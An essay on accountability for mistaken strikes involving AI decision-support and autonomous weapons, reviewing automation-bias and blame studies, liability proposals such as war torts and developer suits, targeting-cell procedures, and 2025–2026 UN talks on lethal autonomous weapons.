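Few studies have tried to repeat the result, and their findings are mixed. The earlier simulator study by Mosier and colleagues had also made some pilots accountable, with no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may make people careful, or careful people may tend to feel responsible. The researchers found this link only when they went back through their data, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment's lack of a significant effect.

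*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment that is a closer military parallel. In it, 52 students had to identify friends and enemies with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable. Accountable students may have noticed when the aid was poor and relied on it less. With so few participants, though, the lack of a difference could also be due to chance.

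An experiment with an AI dashboard for choosing job applicants was less encouraging. People checked the system's output more thoroughly when they were given information about its errors, but not when they were reminded of their own responsibility. This is particularly relevant to military policy because issuing a reminder takes little effort, while describing a system's errors requires testing it first.

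In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, a study with 40 participants, León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021) found that accountability increased resource sharing in a joint task with an AI system. This result concerns cooperation and is only weak evidence about whether accountability helps people catch errors. Wilkins wrote in a thesis that there was "surprisingly little research" on accountability in work with machines.

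Accountability might also make people rely on algorithms too little. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, suggest that people who have to answer for a decision may pay more attention to an algorithm's known imperfections and so discount good advice. Officers who fear blame for trusting a machine might do the same, because they could more easily defend their own mistake as a matter of judgement than one copied from software. If the software was more accurate than they were, more civilians would die as a result.

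Research on accountability helps to explain the mixed results. In their 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more carefully if they know before deciding that they will have to explain their reasoning to an audience whose views they don't know. Accountability for the outcome alone works less well, yet the doctrine mainly attaches consequences to outcomes. An officer who expects questions about every tenth approved target, including the correct ones, has a better reason to check than one who expects questions only after a disaster.

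All these experiments held the person using the machine accountable, whereas the doctrine puts most of the accountability on a commander who may never see the screen. A captain's fear of losing the ship does not make a tired sailor look at the altitude unless it leads the captain to provide training, rest and time to check. Full responsibility could still work in this indirect way, and it might have the most effect on decisions made well before a strike, such as whether to ask for test reports. No experiment has measured how holding a commander accountable affects people further down the chain of command.

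### Whom observers blame

The doctrine is also supposed to satisfy the public that someone will answer for a mistaken strike. Edmond Awad and colleagues tested how people assign blame in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. One driver controlled the car while a second watched and could intervene. Either driver could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have.

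That result partly supports Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. Participants blamed the machine less when a person had also failed, but they did not blame people who had done nothing wrong. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore do too little about faulty cars, and suggested that national safety rules might work better than lawsuits.

People seem to assign blame differently when a weapon makes the choice by itself. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Markus Kneer and Markus Christen (2024) gave people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Sparrow's story about a machine that attacks surrendering soldiers. Many participants were willing to hold the machine morally responsible, which Sparrow thought made no sense. They also partly excused the people who worked with it. They still wanted someone punished, so a finding that nobody was to blame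 would leave many of them dissatisfied.

In a survey experiment reported in *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons*, James Igoe Walsh (2015) found that people still held military and political leaders responsible when the weapons were autonomous, but also held the designers and programmers responsible. On this evidence, the public would accept spreading responsibility more widely than the command regulations do, and would not see this as an excuse for the commander.

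Orders also change how people assign blame. In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Bertram Malle and colleagues described a drone that could attack a terrorist compound at the risk of killing a child. More than 80% of participants thought it should attack, whoever or whatever made the decision. They blamed a human pilot more for calling off the strike than for launching it, but the difference was much smaller for an AI. This seems to be because the pilot's superiors had approved the strike, which gave a pilot who launched it a justification that participants did not extend to the AI.

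Tossell and colleagues describe a different pattern in other research, in which people blame humans more for harmful actions and robots more for harmful inaction. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* reports that studies in this field have not reached a consistent conclusion. Small changes in a story, such as whether a superior gave permission, can evidently reverse the result.

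The studies of cars and weapons are easier to reconcile. Observers seem to look for a human mistake and, if they find one, heavily blame the person who made it. An officer who approves a wrong target from a decision-support system has visibly made a mistake, as the human driver did in Awad's cases, so the software may attract less blame. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon hours before it strikes has made no obvious mistake, so observers may look beyond the commander for someone or something to blame. If this is right, keeping a human in the loop protects the software's makers from blame even when the human had no realistic way to check the software's advice. Nobody has yet tested the two kinds of weapon side by side.

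Knowing a decision's outcome also affects blame. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) that people rate the same decision as worse when it turns out badly, even if they know everything the decision-maker knew. Observers will therefore probably condemn a commander more harshly when a risky decision kills somebody than when the same decision happens to kill nobody.

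These studies show how ordinary people respond to a paragraph in which the researchers state exactly who made which mistake. After a real strike, the public may hear for months only that a commander approved it. Experiments with the public also cannot show how officers would judge the commander, and it is usually officers who decide on a reprimand or a court-martial. They know how such systems work but may sympathise with the accused or want to protect the service.

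### From the laboratory to a targeting cell

Some features of the experiments probably make people look more careful than they would be at work. In Horowitz and Kahn's tests, the advice was wrong half the time. Colonel Ames's system is wrong once in 50 targets, so an officer could approve dozens in a row without finding a mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. Making a system more accurate can therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

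Participants in many experiments also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, which gave them an opinion to defend. Targeting software, by contrast, usually shows an officer a box or a name before the officer has formed an opinion. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's recommendation, which reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. A targeting cell could do this for a sample of its targets, but doing it for every target would lose much of the time the software saves.

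Other differences could make real officers perform better. Intelligence analysts know far more about their work than students know about a game, and they can ask colleagues or order another picture. They also know the people on the screen are real. But they work for many hours and may supervise the same system for months. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, warned that air-defence operators who supervise automated systems tend to lose track of the wider situation and let their skills decay. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short to show either effect.

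The largest gap in the experiments concerns organisations. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* divides the causes of automation bias among users, technical design and the organisations using a system. Most experiments examine the user and some examine the design, but a headquarters decides how many targets an officer must process, what counts as a check and what confidence level the software must reach. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports that Lavender operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the program's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, a perfectly careful operator could have followed every rule and still approved strikes on people the program had wrongly marked.

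A more careful planner might not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, because every official record the planner had might have listed the building as a military target. Experiments in which a careful participant can always find the right answer do not reproduce that kind of failure.

Armed forces could collect better evidence in their own exercises by planting false entries among real ones and counting how many of the false ones each unit approves. They could vary the time allowed, the accuracy of the software and whether officers must explain a random sample of their decisions. The US Army's Patriot exercises before 2003 came close to such a test.

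## Ways to share responsibility beyond the commander

Punishing a commander does not reach the people who set a targeting cell's workload, test its software or maintain its database. Lawyers have proposed several ways to hold those people, or their institutions, responsible for a mistaken strike as well.

| Proposal | Who answers | What someone must prove | Who can enforce it | What victims get |
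|---|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state | A breach of the law of war | Another state, usually by negotiation | Perhaps compensation, through their government |
| War torts | The state | That the strike caused the harm | A claims body that states would have to create | Compensation |
| Developer liability | The supplier | A defect or missing warning that caused the harm | Victims, in civil courts | Compensation and perhaps documents |
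| Duties for testers, approvers and buyers | Named officials | A skipped, careless or false check | The armed forces or the ministry | An explanation, if anyone publishes it |
| Negligence offences | Commanders and planners | A serious failure to take care | Military or national prosecutors | A public trial, if anyone brings charges |

### Making the state pay

States already owe compensation for breaking the law of war. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which binds the United States, a state is responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces", so nobody has to identify a guilty officer. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) point out in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a state can be responsible for breaches by any of its agents, whether they are developing a weapon or using it. Even if Colonel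 Baker did nothing wrong, the state may have failed to take feasible precautions when it sent the system to a new, dusty war zone without measuring its performance.

Some accidents would still go uncompensated. If the state had tested the system properly for that war and the system still mistook a bus for a tank, there might be no breach. Bo and colleagues consider it difficult to establish when an unintended incident amounts to a breach.

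Enforcement depends on governments. After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice under aviation treaties and a 1955 friendship treaty, and the two countries settled before any judgment. The United States announced in 2018 that it was leaving the friendship treaty, and the aviation treaties don't cover schools, so Iran has no obvious way to bring a similar case over Minab. The families probably couldn't sue either, because courts generally refuse to hear claims against a foreign state over what its forces did in a war. Their government can also give up the claim as part of a peace deal.

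Rebecca Crootof's proposed "war torts" would remove the need to prove a breach. In 2016 she proposed holding states liable when an autonomous weapon does something that looks like a war crime, such as sinking a cruise ship, even though nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. In 2022 she extended the idea to civilians harmed by any weapon, even in a lawful attack. Under this strict liability, the relatives of someone killed by Baker's system would only have to show that the strike caused the death.

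A rich state might treat such payments as the price of killing people. After Flight 655, the United States paid $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others. At the lower rate, the 157 deaths that Airwars counted at Minab would cost about $23.6 million. That is nearly eight times the $3 million a year that Congress authorised in 2019 for voluntary payments to civilians harmed by American forces, but very small compared with the cost of a war. Crootof replies that war torts would exist alongside war crimes, much as civil and criminal law do within a country, and that having to pay would give states a reason to prevent accidents, most of which now cost them nothing.

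Two other problems are harder to solve. The first is that if nobody has to prove fault, a government could pay the families without investigating who was at fault or revealing the cause. A claims body would therefore need the power to demand an explanation. The second is that states would have to agree to create the body. The United Nations Compensation Commission paid about $52 billion to victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, so such a body can handle claims on the scale of a war. But the Security Council imposed it on Iraq after its defeat and took the money from its oil exports. A national scheme is more realistic, because Congress could turn voluntary US payments into an entitlement without waiting for a treaty.

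### Suing the developer

A lawsuit against a developer could give victims information that payments from the state might not, because a court can order the company to hand over its documents. In the United States, few victims' lawsuits would reach that stage.

The main obstacle to holding suppliers liable is the government-contractor defence, which the US Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988. A Marine co-pilot had drowned after his helicopter crashed into the sea, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the water pressure. The court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers known to the supplier but not to the government.

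These conditions are poorly suited to software that learns from data. The government can approve a required level of accuracy, but nobody writes precise specifications for how a neural network tells a bus from a tank, so a court might reject the defence. The duty to warn is also limited, since a supplier that never tested its system at dusk knows of no danger to report.

Foreign civilians who sued would probably lose before a court considered any of this. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the American government and companies that had helped build Aegis. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed their case, *Koohi v. United States*, because American law bars claims arising from the armed forces' combat activities. Claims that survive this bar can still fail because of secrecy, as happened when Lieutenant White's family sued Raytheon over the Patriot.

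Congress could make suppliers liable only for hiding a known fault or passing on a misleading error rate. Suppliers can reasonably object to paying for every bad strike, on the grounds that they don't choose where armed forces use their products and that huge claims would drive them out of the market. Those objections don't excuse either kind of conduct. Judges could handle secret evidence with summaries and security-cleared lawyers, as American criminal courts already do.

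### Duties for officials and commanders

Baker relied on the people who tested, approved and bought the system. A SIPRI briefing listed by the United Nations disarmament office describes procurement as the stage at which states carry out legal reviews and specify how people will interact with the machine. States could require an official to sign a statement at that stage describing what the tests covered, and hold the official responsible if the statement was false or careless.

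Britain did something similar for military aircraft after a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review condemned the safety assessment that should have found the danger, and criticised people by name at the Ministry of Defence and two contractors. The ministry then made named senior officers, called duty holders, personally responsible for managing the risk to life from the aircraft they oversee. They answer for a foreseeable risk even if nobody could have foreseen the particular accident.

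Officials held responsible for testing equipment might delay useful equipment to protect themselves, and soldiers could die waiting for it. The duty should therefore cover how carefully and honestly officials report the tests, regardless of what happens in later strikes. An official who writes "nobody has tested this in dust" has met that duty, and a commander can still decide that the need is urgent enough to use the equipment. A bigger weakness is that the ministry would enforce these duties against people who may have skipped a test to meet the ministry's own deadline.

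Negligence offences would cover careless commanders whom an international court would not convict. Bo and colleagues note that international law does not make it a crime to neglect precautions in an attack. National law can go further. In Germany, a commander who negligently fails to supervise subordinates can go to prison for up to three years if one of them commits an international crime that the commander could have foreseen and prevented. This is close to the lesser offence Ohlin wanted, but it does not cover a machine's mistake, because the offence requires a crime by a subordinate. To cover such mistakes, a country would need an offence of launching an attack without checks that were plainly feasible.

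Officers who fear prison may hesitate under fire or hide their mistakes. The law could reduce that risk by punishing only serious negligence in decisions that allowed time for thought. Such a law would exclude the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, but could cover the commanders who reportedly bypassed warnings before the Minab strike. The armed forces would still decide whether to prosecute their own members, as they do for existing American offences.

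### Procedures for a targeting cell

An officer who has to approve a strike tonight needs more immediate help. The article in The Cove that describes the Australian officer's hypothetical ninety-second decision also suggests procedures for targeting cells. These are not official doctrine, but Australian officers might go to war before an official standard exists, which is why the article offers them.

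When the software recommends a target, the operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and any warning about its data. The commander would acknowledge each item before authorising the strike. The cell would flag any recommendation that came from a partner, from data of unknown origin or from a recently updated model. A flagged strike could still go ahead, but it would require fuller records and could trigger a review afterwards.

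The legal adviser would then ask five prepared questions, including whether the target can be distinguished as lawful on evidence "independent of the AI" and what the commander would ask with ten more seconds. The question about independent evidence is probably the most valuable part of the scheme. If there is no such evidence, a commander who goes ahead is knowingly taking a risk, and an inquiry can fairly ask why.

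#### Error rates and second opinions

Commanders should see more than a confidence score, because software that reports 0.94 may be right far less often in a new war. They should also see how many errors the system made, in how many tests and under what conditions. "Three errors in 150 daytime trials, no trials in dust" would take a few seconds to read, and Baker would have learned from it what the 2% figure alone did not show. The risk that an enemy could exploit published weaknesses justifies keeping some details from the public, but not from the officer who has to use the system.

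The author also proposes that a second authority review recommendations that come from a partner or carry a high risk to civilians, with a limit on the delay. If two officers each followed 65% of wrong recommendations, as Skitka's students did, and their mistakes were independent, both would approve only about 42% of the wrong recommendations. But Skitka's pairs did no better than people working alone. The second officer should therefore see different evidence, such as a recent image without the software's label, or at least form an opinion before hearing the first officer's.

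#### Records that survive the strike

After each strike, the unit would record which model it used, the confidence score, the evidence that supported the target and any flags. Higher headquarters would collect these records, which could reveal errors that no single unit would notice. Someone would also have to find out whom the strikes killed, so that headquarters could compare the scores with the results. Suppose a headquarters has records of 50 strikes, each with a confidence score of 0.94. If the score is accurate, about three of the strikes should be mistakes, and the chance of seven or more mistakes is about 3%. If the system is right only 80% of the time, that chance is about 90%.

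Investigators also need records that survive. A drone that explodes on its target destroys any data it has not transmitted, and the Patriot battalion that shot down Lieutenant White had recorders that weren't working. Armed forces should keep a copy of the records outside the unit, along with the exact version of the model, so that investigators can rerun it on the same data. Even then, investigators may learn how the system responds to changes in light or angle without learning why. Bo and colleagues think that logs and audits could help trace decisions back to people, but that the practical effects are poorly understood.

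#### New versions and refusals

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. The author wants Australia to decide when updating, retraining or replacing the model behind a decision-support system should trigger a new review. The author cites the American government's break with Anthropic in early 2026 as an example of how a supplier can change while the armed forces are still writing their rules. A full legal review of every update would delay urgent repairs, so it would be better to test each version automatically on a fixed set of cases and call in lawyers if it does worse or gets a new use.

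The article ends by telling officers, "You can say no." This may be hard in practice, because soldiers must refuse plainly illegal orders, but an order to use an approved system with an unknown error rate usually isn't plainly illegal. A recognised right of refusal would let an officer decline in writing when nobody had tested the system for the conditions at hand. An army can't let every officer choose weapons in the middle of a battle, so a superior could overrule the refusal, also in writing, and would then be the one responsible for the untested risk. This right would also make Champagne and Tonkens's idea of consent more realistic, since officers who accepted a system would have had a real chance to decline it.

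### Whether sharing responsibility dilutes it

If five people answer for a strike, each may take it less seriously, and an inquiry may end with all of them blaming one another. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. The worry is reasonable because cadets in experiments felt less responsible when they worked with an AI. Officials have already cited several layers of possible mistakes to explain the slow Minab inquiry. In his Lieber Institute article, Mako warns that dispersed responsibility could encourage careless use of weapons, yet he also proposes dividing liability among programmers, manufacturers and commanders according to the risk allocated to each. He doesn't explain how to set the shares.

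Holding more people responsible doesn't have to make each of them less responsible. When two careless drivers cause one crash, many courts let the victim claim the full damages from either of them. Under US Army policy, holding a subordinate accountable likewise does not reduce the commander's overall responsibility.

Responsibility is most likely to be diluted when several people approve the same thing, because each can assume that another has checked it. This is less likely if each person signs for something different. In Baker's case, a tester would sign for the error rate and the conditions in which it was measured, an official at headquarters for sending the system to the new war, and Baker for the area and hours of its use. If dust caused the mistakes, the inquiry would know whom to ask about the missing tests. Baker would still have to explain the strikes, but could be reprimanded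 only if Baker's own decisions were at fault.

Bo and colleagues recommend that states settle "who should do what, when and where", because it remains unclear how the duties are divided and when they fall on the commander alone. But people can sign a list of these duties without reading it, and a government can keep it secret. The full-responsibility doctrine at least identifies one responsible person immediately. Armed forces could keep that advantage by having the commander give the first account of a strike within days, while investigators examine the roles of everyone else who signed.

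### What states have agreed

Governments have discussed some of these duties at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the expert group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. The Cove describes these states as advocating "meaningful human control", but the passages quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) are about starting negotiations, and the group's draft that December used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A year later, Automated Decision Research counted 76 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the group's text.

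The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) keeps states and individuals responsible for their decisions throughout a weapon's life. States would have to investigate incidents that may have broken the law of war. They should also train operators and review changes that significantly affect how a weapon selects targets. The draft prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. That rule would make it easier to argue that a state broke the law by sending a system to war without measuring its effects, even if the commander could not have known what they would be.

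The draft does not address compensation, suppliers' liability, surviving records or the publication of findings. The investigations it requires are internal and cover only possible violations, so an armed force that called a strike an honest accident might never have to investigate it.

The draft's wording may also be stronger than what states later accepted. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and its chair said the report included measures on responsibility and accountability. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standards. Even so, Human Rights Watch judged the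 text good enough to start negotiations (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

The adopted definition covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that this might include sensors and analytical software that only feed data to an autonomous weapon, which might then need legal review. It is unclear whether states intended this. Software that helps a person choose a target for an ordinary missile would probably remain outside the definition.

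The review conference that November gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to elaborate an instrument, but refused them a mandate to negotiate one. Løvold reports that a clear majority had earlier backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By the final morning, the text no longer included even the words "prohibitions and restrictions". Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, according to JURIST.

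Because the conference works by consensus, either Russia or the United States can block binding rules there. But even without a treaty, an army's headquarters can order it to tell officers how a system performed in tests, keep a copy of the model and let a captain refuse an untested system.
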